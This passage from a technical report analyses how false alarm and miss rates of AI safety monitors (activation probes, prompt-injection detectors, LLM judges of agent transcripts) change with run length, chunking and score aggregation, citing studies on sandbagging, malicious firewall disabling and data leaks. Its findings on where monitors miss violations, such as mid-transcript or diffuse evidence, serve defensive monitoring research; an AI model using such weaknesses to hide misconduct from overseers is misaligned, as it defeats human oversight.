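The effective number of chunks summarises all this dependence in one figure: it is the number of independent chunks that would give the false alarm rate actually observed. To estimate it, a developer runs the monitor on benign runs of similar length and records the share of chunks flagged, p, and the share of runs flagged, F. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^m = F for m gives

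effective number of chunks = ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − F) / p

Suppose a developer has 2,000 benign runs of 100 chunks. The monitor flags 200 of the 200,000 chunks, and they fall in 40 of the runs. Then p is 0.1%, F is 2%, and the effective number is about 20, so θ is about 0.2. In Raghav's simulated episodes, a 5% rate per call and a 59% rate per episode correspond to about 17 effective calls, against a median of 23 actual ones. (This is only a rough figure, because the episodes varied in length and Raghav set the 5% on a different group of them.)

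Developers who have a few long runs instead of many short ones can count clumps directly. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes the usual estimate of θ, which is the number of clumps divided by the number of flags. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) separates clumps by dividing the sequence into blocks and counting each block that contains a flag as one clump. Leadbetter advises making blocks long enough to hold nearly any clump, but short compared with the gaps between clumps.

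A value of θ measured on short runs is roughly right for long ones if dependence is purely local, because the effective number then grows in proportion to n. With run-level traits, it is far too high for long runs. In the population where 5% of runs have p = 2%, the effective number is 9 for runs of 10 chunks, 44 for 100 and 51 for 1,000, and it stays at 51 for longer runs. A developer who measured θ = 0.44 on runs of 100 chunks would predict a false alarm rate of 36% for runs of 1,000, but the true rate is 5%.

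Cutting long runs into short pieces causes a smaller error, because some cuts split a clump. If every clump is five chunks long, a ten-chunk piece overlaps any clump that starts in one of 14 positions. This raises the estimated effective number from 2 to 2.8, and the prediction for 1,000 chunks from 18% to 24%.

Clumps can also shrink as the threshold rises. This matters because developers often measure dependence at a loose threshold, which gives them plenty of flags, and then deploy a stricter one. If scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, a flagged chunk's neighbour has a 44% chance of being flagged too at a threshold that flags 0.1% of chunks, but only about a 26% chance at one that flags 1 in a million. Leadbetter notes that θ rises to 1 in the limit for Gaussian sequences whose correlations die out quickly enough with distance. For such sequences, a value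 of θ measured at a loose threshold would make the strict one look safer than it is. Clumping is more persistent when windows overlap heavily. *Poisson limit theorem for the number of excursions above high and medium* (2023) describes Gaussian processes with rough paths, sampled more and more finely as the threshold rises, in which the exceedances still come in short groups.

We can distinguish local clumping from run-level traits by splitting each long benign run in half and comparing the second halves that follow a flagged first half with those that don't. For runs of 1,000 chunks with p = 0.1% and clumps of five, the monitor flags about 10% of second halves in both groups, apart from the occasional clump that straddles the middle. In the population with 5% noisy runs, it flags nearly all the second halves that follow a flagged first half and almost none of the others.

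The extremal index also assumes that the sequence behaves the same way throughout, and few long agent runs do. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* notes that the index is hard even to define without that assumption.

A developer who only has data from short runs can still bound the false alarm rate on longer ones. Suppose the monitor flags 4.3% of benign 100-chunk runs, and each 100-chunk stretch of a longer run is just as likely to cause a false alarm. A 1,000-chunk run contains ten such stretches, so its false alarm rate is at least 4.3% and, by the union bound, at most 43%. Independent stretches would give 36%, and the noisy-run population gives 5%. Only data from long runs can show where in that range a particular monitor falls.

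## How much do false alarms grow in monitors that have been measured?

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on short prompts and on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 82% of the long benign prompts and another flagged none, although neither had flagged much more than 1% of the short ones.

The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe gives one score to the whole prompt. The team trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on a validation set, which contained only short prompts. They used the same set to choose each probe's threshold, counting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They kept that threshold for every test, regardless of prompt length.

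The team built the long benign prompts from ordinary coding requests in the short test set. For each request, they had Gemini recall several related GitHub repositories, kept those with permissive licences, and added the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way from a separate set of harmful requests, which they placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

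| Probe | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0% |
| Highest exponential average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, default version | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Rolling window (the team's selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
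| Attention, trained on long contexts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Linear mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |

A MultiMax probe has several heads that each score every token, and it adds up the heads' highest scores. The exponential-average probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value that average reaches. The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and reports the highest. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt with learned weights, and the linear probe does so with equal weights.

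The two probes that average over the whole input missed 10% and 14% of short attacks but 88% and 99% of long ones, which shows how badly dilution can reduce detection. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", but in their results the plain attention probe flagged no benign long prompts and very few harmful ones.

### Comparing the probes with the independence formula

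The independence formula requires a number of chunks, but these probes give each prompt a single score. We can still apply it by treating a long prompt as a string of short ones, each with the probe's short-prompt false positive rate. If we assume a short prompt has 10,000 tokens, a long one is equivalent to 90 of them. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, the formula predicts a false positive rate of 1 − 0.9888⁹⁰, or 64%, and the actual rate was 82%. For the rolling-window probe, it predicts 47%, and the actual rate was 1.23%.

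The 10,000-token length is a guess based on the team's upper limit for short attack prompts, and ordinary requests are probably shorter. With 1,000-token prompts, the formula would predict false alarm rates of nearly 100% for both probes. It matches the 20-head probe if short prompts have about 5,900 tokens, but the rolling-window probe only if they have about 510,000. Both probes scored the same prompts, so no single length makes the formula fit both.

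A long prompt was as likely to raise a false alarm as a set of about 153 independent short prompts for the 20-head probe, 30 for the attention-trained MultiMax probe, 14 for the exponential average and fewer than 2 for the rolling window. Even the last figure may overstate the growth. Judging by the percentages, the test used about 812 long benign prompts, so the rolling window probe flagged only about ten of them, and the rise in its false alarm rate from 0.7% to 1.23% could be chance.

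Much of the difference seems to come from how a probe combines token scores. A rolling-window probe with 20 heads flagged 1.0% of the long benign prompts. A version trained the same way, but using each head's highest single-token score at test time, flagged 6.5%. Both versions flagged about 0.5% of short prompts. The single-token version missed no long attacks, while the windowed version missed 5.2%.

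The 20-head MultiMax probe may exceed the formula's prediction because it adds up 20 maxima. Each head's highest score tends to rise as the prompt gets longer, so the total can rise for nearly every long prompt, even those with no single alarming passage. But the default version of the same design flagged only 7.76%, and some MultiMax probes' results varied widely with the random starting point. With only one selected copy of each, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the number of heads.

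### What the low miss rates mean

The zero miss rates at the top of the table make these probes look better than they are. A probe that flags 82% of benign long prompts will flag most long attacks whether or not it detects the harmful request. The 20-head probe missed 9.5% of short attacks. If it failed to detect the harmful request in the same share of long attacks, but the added code triggered it 82% of the time anyway, it would miss only about 1.7% of long attacks (9.5% × 18%).

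The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. False flags can't explain this difference in the same way, because the probe rarely flagged the added code. The two sets contained different harmful requests, so those in the long set may have been easier to recognise.

The attention probe trained on long prompts is the best evidence that a probe can keep both misses and false positives low. Long-context training cut its misses from 88% to 1.3% and left its false positive rate at 1.2%, so the attention design itself could handle long prompts. But this training took 22 times the resources, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory and the team had to keep moving data in and out. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for searching over programs, found a design that did almost as well with only short-context training.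 Its weighted error across all the tests was 2.53%, against 2.38% for the attention probe with long-context training.

Applying any of these rates directly to agents would be risky. The filler is repository code chosen to suit a single request, whereas an agent collects a mixture of logs, web pages and failed commands. The prompts contain none of an agent's actions, and the long-context tests cover only cyber misuse. The long prompts are also all close to the maximum length, so each probe's curve has only two points.

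The team also never reset the thresholds for length, so the 82% figure applies to a 20-head probe tuned on short prompts and then deployed unchanged on long ones. A probe that misses no long attacks may have room for a much stricter threshold, so the 20-head probe could still be useful on long prompts.

### A false positive rate measured at seven lengths

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms at more lengths for a different kind of monitor, a small text classifier that detects prompt injections. It scores windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the last, and the highest window score becomes the document's score. They cut 500 benign documents at each of seven lengths from a pooled collection of Hillary Clinton's emails and kept the threshold at 0.5.

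The last column below is predicted from the 100-word result alone, assuming that the 100-word pieces of a document are independent. The chance of no alarm in 500 words is then 0.694⁵.

| Words | Windows | Benign documents flagged | Predicted from the 100-word rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | – |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 83.9% |
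| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 99.9% |

The prediction is never off by more than two percentage points. Neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, but this makes only nearby windows dependent on each other, so the false alarm rate keeps growing with length.

The way the team made the documents probably makes the formula fit better. They took slices from a single pool of emails so that length would be the main thing that changed. As a result, a 2,000-word document is much like twenty 100-word ones joined together. Real long documents often keep one subject or format throughout, so their false alarm rate could level off, as it did in the noisy-run example.

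The classifier could still tell benign and injected documents apart at 2,000 words. A randomly chosen injected document scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 99.8% of the time. A threshold strict enough to flag none of the 500 benign documents would have caught 96.8% of the injected ones. So the problem was the fixed threshold, as Szczepaniak and colleagues point out. At that length, the highest of about 400 benign scores was always above 0.5.

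### From flagged tool outputs to flagged tasks

Liu's replayed agent tasks are shorter, but they show how false positives on individual tool outputs add up to false alarms on whole tasks. The 97 tasks in the AgentDojo set produced 339 benign tool outputs, about 3.5 per task. Liu applied the any-chunk rule to each task. The last column applies the independence formula to a task of average length.

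| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks flagged | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocked far fewer tasks, because its false positives tended to occur together in the same tasks. Differences in task length can't explain the gap, since both detectors scored the same set of tasks. A developer who chose the detector with the lower false positive rate per output would pick ProtectAI v2, which interrupts more users.

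At the other extreme, ProtectAI v1's 12 false positives fell in 12 different tasks, so its task rate is as high as the union bound allows. But on τ-bench, the customer-service set, the same detector flagged 5.1% of outputs and only 6.8% of tasks, or about 78 outputs in 46 tasks. So whether false positives cluster depends on the text as well as the detector.

Some of these errors would recur every time an agent performed a routine step. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a one-line message confirming a password change, so it would flag every session in which an agent changes a password.

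Liu's replay probably understates how many outputs a real agent would produce, because it makes only the tool calls in each task's reference solution. A real agent also opens the wrong files and retries failed calls, and the detector has to check those outputs too.

### Injection detectors on long documents

Some detectors that rarely flag short tool outputs flag most long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on academic papers, résumés, email threads and code reviews, which ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of the benign papers, 41% of the résumés, 95% of the email threads and 73% of the code reviews. It missed at most 5% of the injected documents in any category. In the AgentDojo replay, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and 0% of benign tool outputs.

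Length may not explain the whole difference, because the older Prompt Guard had a lower false alarm rate on the long documents. It flagged 31.9% of the benign AgentDojo outputs but at most 4% of the benign long documents, and it missed between 37% and 98% of the injections in long documents. The two studies also used different texts, different attacks and possibly different detector settings, any of which could matter as much as length.

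Several other detectors gave nearly the same answer for every long document. Two flagged all of them, benign or not, and two flagged none. With 100 synthetic documents in each category, the percentages are uncertain by up to about ten points, which matters little for results this extreme. The main test scored whole documents, so it doesn't show how much an any-chunk rule would raise false alarms.

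### When the threshold is set on whole runs

A developer can keep the false alarm rate from growing by setting the threshold on whole runs from the start, but the monitor then misses more failures or raises alarms later. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) measured this effect in monitors that predict whether an agent will fail its task. The monitor scores the run so far after each step and raises an alarm if any score is above the threshold. An alarm counts as false if the run goes on to succeed.

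The team trained the monitors to give high scores to the last few steps of failing runs. They measured ranking quality by AUPRC, which averages a monitor's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores the share of steps that are positive. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the best monitor reached 0.900, against 0.363 for random scores. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a command line, the best reached 0.557, against 0.070 for random scores.

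The WebArena monitor had a better ranking than the TerminalBench monitor, but its alarms caught fewer failed runs. The team chose thresholds that would give a false alarm on at most 10% of successful runs in a calibration set. At those thresholds, the WebArena monitor flagged 28.7% of failed runs, but only 0.7% before the last few steps. The TerminalBench monitor flagged 96.5%, with 17.8% flagged before the last few steps. Allowing twice as many false alarms raised the share flagged early to 33.5% on TerminalBench, but only to 0.8% on WebArena.

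The make-up of the WebArena set helps explain this. About 92% of its runs fail, so most of the negative steps in the ranking test probably come from earlier in failing runs. A monitor can therefore get a high AUPRC mainly by distinguishing late steps in failing runs from early ones. But the alarm threshold depends on the highest score in each successful run. If a few successful runs each contain one high-scoring step, the threshold has to rise above those scores, even though so few steps barely change the AUPRC.

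Longer runs don't explain the poor alarms either, since WebArena runs averaged about 9 steps and TerminalBench runs about 37. The result is uncertain, though, because the test set contained only about 40 successful WebArena runs.

Huang and colleagues also report results on a larger WebArena set, which adds runs by two newer agents and in which 22% of runs succeeded. On this set the monitor had a lower AUPRC, 0.836, but caught 51% of failed runs before their final step, with a false alarm rate of 7.4%. Most of these alarms still came too late to be much use. On average, only 3.5% of a failed run remained when the alarm went off, counting missed failures as zero.

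## Does reading the whole transcript in one call avoid the problem?

A language model with a large enough context window can read a whole trajectory at once and give a single verdict, so the trajectory false alarm rate is the false alarm rate of that verdict. If that rate is 0.4%, a benign run with 100 actions has a 0.4% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 33% for 100 independent checks at the same rate.

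Reading the whole transcript in one call avoids the problem only if the verdict is as reliable on a long run as on a short one. The Gemini probes in the previous section also gave one score per prompt, and some of them flagged far more long benign prompts than short ones. According to *LOCA-bench* (2026), even language models that accept millions of tokens tend to become less consistent and make more errors as their context fills up. As runs get longer, a monitor that reads everything at once could therefore miss more violations, flag more benign runs, or both.

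### Missed violations in very long transcripts

In an experiment published in May 2026, researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify transcripts of coding agents. Some transcripts, from a benchmark called MonitorBench, showed an agent maliciously disabling a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work came before these transcripts, the models missed the violation 2 to 30 times as often.

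The monitors answered only yes or no. The researchers adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. One model may have missed more than another only because its prompt made it flag less often. Comparing the same model at two transcript lengths is safer, because the prompt stays the same.

The model may be missing more violations in long transcripts because it is worse at recognising them there, or because it is more reluctant to flag anything. If it is more reluctant, its false alarm rate would fall, and prompting it to be more suspicious might catch some of the missed violations. Numerical scores from the model would help to distinguish these explanations.

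The researchers also added a single, plainly harmful command to otherwise clean transcripts. All three models found it much less often in long transcripts than in short ones, and detection was worst when the command was near the middle. Position also mattered in the firewall cases. With 500,000 tokens of benign work before the violation and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning detected only 5% of them. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

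Giving a model more room to reason usually helped, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the firewall transcripts with benign work in front, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra room. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped it find the obvious commands, but not the subtler firewall cases with 300,000 tokens of benign work on each side.

Fine-tuning had a similar limit. The researchers trained an older model, GPT-4.1, on transcripts of about 65,000 tokens with harmful commands inserted. It became much better at finding similar commands but showed no statistically significant improvement on the firewall cases.

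Checking repeatedly during the run also raised detection. At each check, the monitor read everything the agent had done so far, so a harmful action was still recent at one of the checks. But repeated checks bring back the multiple testing problem. If each check has a 2% false positive rate, ten checks could flag anywhere from 2% to 20% of benign runs, and would flag 18% if false positives were independent across checks. The checks share most of their text, so the rate would probably be below 18%.

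### False alarms from whole-run verdicts

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream trajectory monitors were on safe runs. These figures are shares of alarms, so they depend on how many of the test runs were safe. They show that whole-run monitors raise many false alarms, but they don't show whether longer runs cause more of them.

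A monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, isn't enough to answer that question either. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct runs and compared how often a judge flagged the faulty runs and the originals. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. It appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault. But those faults didn't change the reply, so the judge saw the same text for the faulty runs as for the originals, and its recall was just its false alarm rate.

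*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) also compared matched runs. In the task, an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much the user owes to friends, and pays them. The team added unrelated emails and file searches to vary the length of the runs from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each run had a malicious and a benign version, which differed only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person or from the wrong budget. A monitor read the whole run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

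Yang and colleagues measured the "suspicion gap", the average score of the malicious runs minus the average score of the benign ones. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors sometimes gave benign runs higher scores than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap had shrunk to almost nothing by 50,000 tokens. The gap fell most sharply for two of the four kinds of violation. For the other two, it was small at every length, so context length can't be the main cause of those small gaps.

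A shrinking gap shows that the monitor is getting worse at telling the runs apart, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate. If every benign run scored 3 and the threshold was 4, the monitor would raise no false alarms, however small the gap. The averages are also uncertain, because each combination of length and position had only 20 runs.

Longer runs in this test often contained a larger share of added material, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. Two kinds of violation showed the sharpest decline. For one, the added share rose from about 10% in runs of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens to 47% in the next length group. For the other, the share stayed at about 10% or less at every length and the gap still closed, so the added material is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

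The team's remedy splits the work into two calls. The first reads the whole run and writes a ledger, which lists the relevant facts in neutral terms, such as who received each payment. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. For Sonnet 4.5, the ledger kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder kinds. The ledger also avoided a problem with refusals. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to score at least 80% of the runs with one kind of violation, and an operator would have had to decide whether to count a refusal as an alarm.

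The first call still has to read the whole run, and the judge can't detect a payment that the ledger leaves out. Yang and colleagues also wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, so covering them all would take four ledgers and four verdicts. If each verdict had a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate could reach 4%. But the number of verdicts doesn't grow with the length of the run, as it does under the any-chunk rule.

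Some models seem to cope with longer runs much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell if an assistant had leaked another customer's data to the customer it was serving. The monitors were given two versions of the same session, which differed only in the other customer's data, and a rule for comparing them. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, the balanced accuracy of two of the seven models fell by up to 39 percentage points, while the rest stayed level or improved. The average across models hid this difference because it declined smoothly. The sessions were synthetic and fairly short, and the task was to compare a single stated value, so these results may not carry over to open-ended monitoring.

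Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes irrelevant context changing some of a model's answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while overall accuracy barely moves. Different models change their answers on different examples. A monitor could therefore have the same overall accuracy on long runs as on short ones but interrupt different users.

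### Reviewing more actions at once

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) measures both missed errors and false alarms as a monitor reviews more actions per call. The monitor reads an agent's planned actions and approves or rejects them before they run. The researchers used correct plans from a simulated retail help desk and from AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several apps. They made faulty copies by replacing one action in a plan with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't requested.

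For each plan, six language models separately reviewed the last 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 actions, with the correct or faulty action always at the end. "Catch" is the share of faulty plans rejected, and "false rejection" is the share of clean plans rejected. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on the retail tasks. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the monitor also saw the results of the earlier actions in the batch.

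| Actions reviewed | Catch | False rejection | Catch, with results | False rejection, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 76.5% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 76.0% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 80.0% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 78.0% | 29.0% |

The eight-action review had the highest catch rate in the main test, but it also rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans, so its verdict was almost useless for telling faulty plans from clean ones. The difference between the catch rate and the false rejection rate was 60 percentage points at two actions and only 3.5 at eight.

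In both sets of tasks, all six models separated faulty plans from clean ones best when the review covered one or two actions. Stronger models did better on short reviews but still failed on long retail reviews. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed one action, it caught 98.5% of the faulty plans and rejected one of the 31 clean plans. When it reviewed eight actions, it rejected every plan, faulty or clean.

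The main cause on the retail tasks seems to be missing information. Suppose an agent plans to look up an order and then exchange an item in it. If the monitor reviews the exchange on its own, the lookup has already run and the monitor can see the order's details. If it reviews both actions together, neither has run, so it can't check the exchange against the order. The prompt instructed the models not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but this didn't prevent the rejections. Llama cited missing evidence or results in 26% of its rejections of clean retail plans when it reviewed one or two actions at a time, and in 59% when it reviewed five or eight.

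To test this explanation, Han and colleagues replayed the correct plans, recorded the results, and gave the monitor the result of every action except the one being judged (the second test in the table). At eight actions, the false rejection rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, below the rate for a single action. The catch rate also fell, from 97.0% to 78.0%, so much of its earlier rise had come from the monitor rejecting more plans of every kind.

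On AppWorld, supplying the results helped less. Without the results, Llama's false rejection rate rose from 32.0% at one action to 81.5% at eight, and with them it still reached 62.5%. About 44% of the AppWorld results were empty, so there was less information to restore. The team could not explain the rest of the rise.

These experiments vary the number of actions in a review, which is different from context length. Reviews with more actions contained less text, because unexecuted actions replaced earlier actions and their results. The median prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens at one action to 3,264 at eight. Adding meaningless text to the eight-action reviews left Llama's false rejection rate at 96.8%, so the shorter prompts didn't cause the high rate.

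A completed transcript includes the results of the agent's actions, so the test that included those results is closer to reading a whole transcript. In that test, false rejection grew with length on AppWorld but not on retail tasks. Neither finding provides much evidence about transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Missing tool outputs don't have to cause mass rejection, either. Claude Code's action monitor receives no tool outputs, and its false positive rate is 0.4%, though it uses a different model and prompt on different work.

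The retail percentages are imprecise because the benchmark contained only 31 clean plans, from 17 tasks, with the required seven or more correct actions before the one under review. The 95% interval for Llama's false rejection rate is 26% to 59% at one action and 79% to 98% at eight. This is enough to show a large increase, but not the exact shape of the curve. AppWorld had 200 clean plans and also showed a large increase.

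The false rejection rate depends on who wrote the plan. The clean plans came from the benchmarks' reference solutions. When Llama reviewed correct retail plans that an agent had drafted, it rejected 9% of those with one action, 29% of those with three and 28% of those with eight. These drafts are closer to what a deployed monitor would review. Llama also had the results of everything the agent had done before drafting the plan, which may be why the rate stopped rising.

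### Would a different threshold or verdict format help?

Longer reviews made the models worse at ranking faulty plans above clean ones, which a new threshold can't fix. A stricter threshold could correct only for a general rise in suspicion. The team tested this by asking for an error probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. On the retail tasks, a random faulty plan scored higher than a random clean one 81% of the time when Llama reviewed two actions, but only 61% of the time when it reviewed eight. For Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 99% to 79%.

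On AppWorld, five of the six models showed no clear decline in ranking between two and eight actions, so a shifted threshold may explain more of the rise there. Even so, resetting the threshold for eight-action reviews restored only about half of the performance Llama had lost compared with one-action reviews. For the two other open models, it restored 17% and 5%.

Letting the monitor say it couldn't decide didn't solve the problem in the long retail reviews either. Llama deferred judgement on 19 of the 31 clean eight-action plans and rejected 9 of the other 12.

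The team also asked Llama for a separate verdict on each action within a single call, and rejected the plan if any action failed. This is still an any-chunk rule, with one action per chunk. On clean retail plans, the false rejection rate was 16% with one action and 94% with five. If mistakes were independent at 16% per action, the rate with five would be only 58%. The missing results probably made each action look more suspicious as the batch grew, so the false positive rate per action would rise along with the number of actions.

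### Combining overlapping reviews

Han and colleagues then combined the verdicts from all five review lengths. If any of the five reviews led to a rejection, the monitor rejected the plan. On the retail tasks, this gave a false rejection rate of 100% for all six models.

That result is less of a warning about the any-chunk rule than it seems, because the five reviews all judge the same final action. They are also nested, so the eight-action review contains the five-action review, which contains the three-action one, and so on. Chunks of a trajectory usually cover different parts of it, with at most a short overlap between neighbours.

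The 100% figure also adds little to the individual results, because five of the six models already rejected every clean retail plan at eight actions. Only Llama had accepted any, and the other four reviews led it to reject the remaining two.

The effect of overlap between reviews is clearer on AppWorld, where Opus 4.8 falsely rejected between 31.0% and 70.5% of clean plans across the five lengths. If its mistakes had been independent, the combined rule would have rejected 99% of clean plans. It rejected 78.0%, not much more than the worst single review. Repeated checks on a growing transcript overlap in a similar way, so their combined false alarm rate may also be well below what independence would predict.

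Requiring a majority of the five reviews (at least three) to reject a plan gave fewer false alarms than requiring only one. But for Opus 4.8 on retail tasks, the majority rule still had a false rejection rate of 35.5%, compared with 3.2% for the one-action review alone. In all twelve combinations of model and task set, the majority rule was worse at separating faulty plans from clean ones than the best single review length. Adding unreliable long reviews to a good short one made the decision worse and took five times as many calls.

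### Chunks and whole transcripts compared on the same runs

An experiment published in August 2026 compared chunked monitoring with whole-transcript monitoring. It used 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset of agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged (deliberately performed below its ability) in the other 260. No transcript was longer than 150,000 tokens.

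GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100 in two ways. One version read the whole transcript at once. The other scored chunks of 20 consecutive messages and used the highest chunk score as the transcript's score. Both raised an alarm at 50.

Chunking recovered many of the violations that the whole-transcript reading missed. The share was about 93% when the agent deliberately solved only part of a problem, 86% when it imitated a weaker model, and 45% when it refused. The gain was small for sabotage. Chunking missed only one violation that the whole-transcript reading caught.

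Some failures didn't depend on how much the monitor read at once. Neither version detected any of the 53 runs in which the agent had been told to reason about its task in unusual ways, or any of the 17 in which it gave up with resources left. Both gave these runs scores near zero. Splitting a transcript into chunks can help when the rest of the text obscures the behaviour, but not when the monitor doesn't recognise the behaviour in any chunk.

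GPT-4.1 mini accepts a million tokens and, in OpenAI's own tests, found every planted fact wherever it was placed. Its trouble with whole transcripts here is surprising because they were far shorter, but finding a specific fact may be easier than judging an agent's conduct. The researchers suspect chunking helped because the evidence of sandbagging was concentrated in a few turns, but they didn't measure this.

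The chunked monitor flagged none of the 293 benign runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its trajectory false alarm rate is 3/293, or about 1%, for independent runs of similar length and content. If the true rate were 1%, runs ten times as long could have a false alarm rate of almost 10%.

There may have been no false alarms partly because most scores were close to 0 or 100, so ordinary chunks seldom came near the threshold of 50. Taking the maximum score across chunks adds few false alarms when nearly every benign chunk scores close to zero, but one unusual type of file could change that.

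The experiment covered one small model, one chunk size and one type of misconduct, and researchers had prompted nearly all of the sandbagging. It also used a threshold of 50 for both monitors, which may be more lenient for the whole-transcript monitor because the highest of several chunk scores tends to exceed a single score. A lower threshold for whole transcripts might have recovered some of the same violations, but the researchers didn't test how many benign runs it would have flagged.

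## Which way of combining chunk scores misses least at a fixed false alarm rate?

Any aggregation rule can have a low false alarm rate if its threshold is strict enough, so a fair comparison sets every rule to the same trajectory false alarm rate and counts the violations each one misses. The result depends mainly on how the evidence of a violation is spread over the run. The maximum is hard to beat when one chunk contains clear evidence of the violation. When every chunk is slightly suspicious, the maximum is close to useless and the mean does very well.

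The calculations below use a simple model in which benign chunk scores are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each rule's threshold flags 1% of benign runs.

### What the maximum costs

Suppose a violation occupies one chunk and raises that chunk's score by 4 standard deviations on average. Under the any-chunk rule, the threshold τ for a run of n chunks must satisfy Φ(τ)ⁿ = 0.99, where Φ(x) is the share of benign scores below x. The chunk with the violation reaches the threshold with probability Φ(4 − τ).

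| Chunks per run | Threshold | Bad chunk caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 82% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 4.42 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 23% |

The bad chunk is equally suspicious in every row, so the whole decline comes from the rising threshold.

The monitor is more likely to catch a run with several bad chunks, because it needs to catch only one of them. In a run of 2,000 chunks, it catches at least one of three bad chunks 71% of the time and at least one of five 87% of the time. These figures assume that the chunks' scores vary independently. If an agent runs nearly the same harmful command five times, the five scores will be nearly the same too, and the repeats will add little to the chance of catching it.

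The any-chunk rule does much worse when the same amount of evidence is split into weaker pieces. Suppose four chunks' scores are each raised by 2, instead of one chunk's score by 4. Someone who knew which four to add up would see a total 8 higher than usual, with a standard deviation of 2, so the signal would still be 4 standard deviations. But in a run of 100 chunks, the any-chunk rule flags at least one of the four only 16% of the time. With sixteen chunks raised by 1 each, it flags at least one of them 5% of the time.

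### Concentrated and diffuse evidence

The mean of 100 benign scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.233 keeps the false alarm rate at 1%. One bad chunk raises the mean by 0.04, and a monitor using the mean catches it about 3% of the time, compared with 61% for the maximum. If a violation instead raises all 100 scores by 0.4, the mean catches it about 95% of the time and the maximum about 4%.

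The same trade-off appears in statistics when someone runs many tests to find out whether at least one effect is real. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the maximum with a sum of squared scores, the idea behind the analysis of variance. To detect a single real effect among p tests, the sum of squares needs that effect to be at least about p^(1/4) standard deviations, while the maximum needs about √(2 ln p). For a million tests, these thresholds are about 32 and 5.3 standard deviations.

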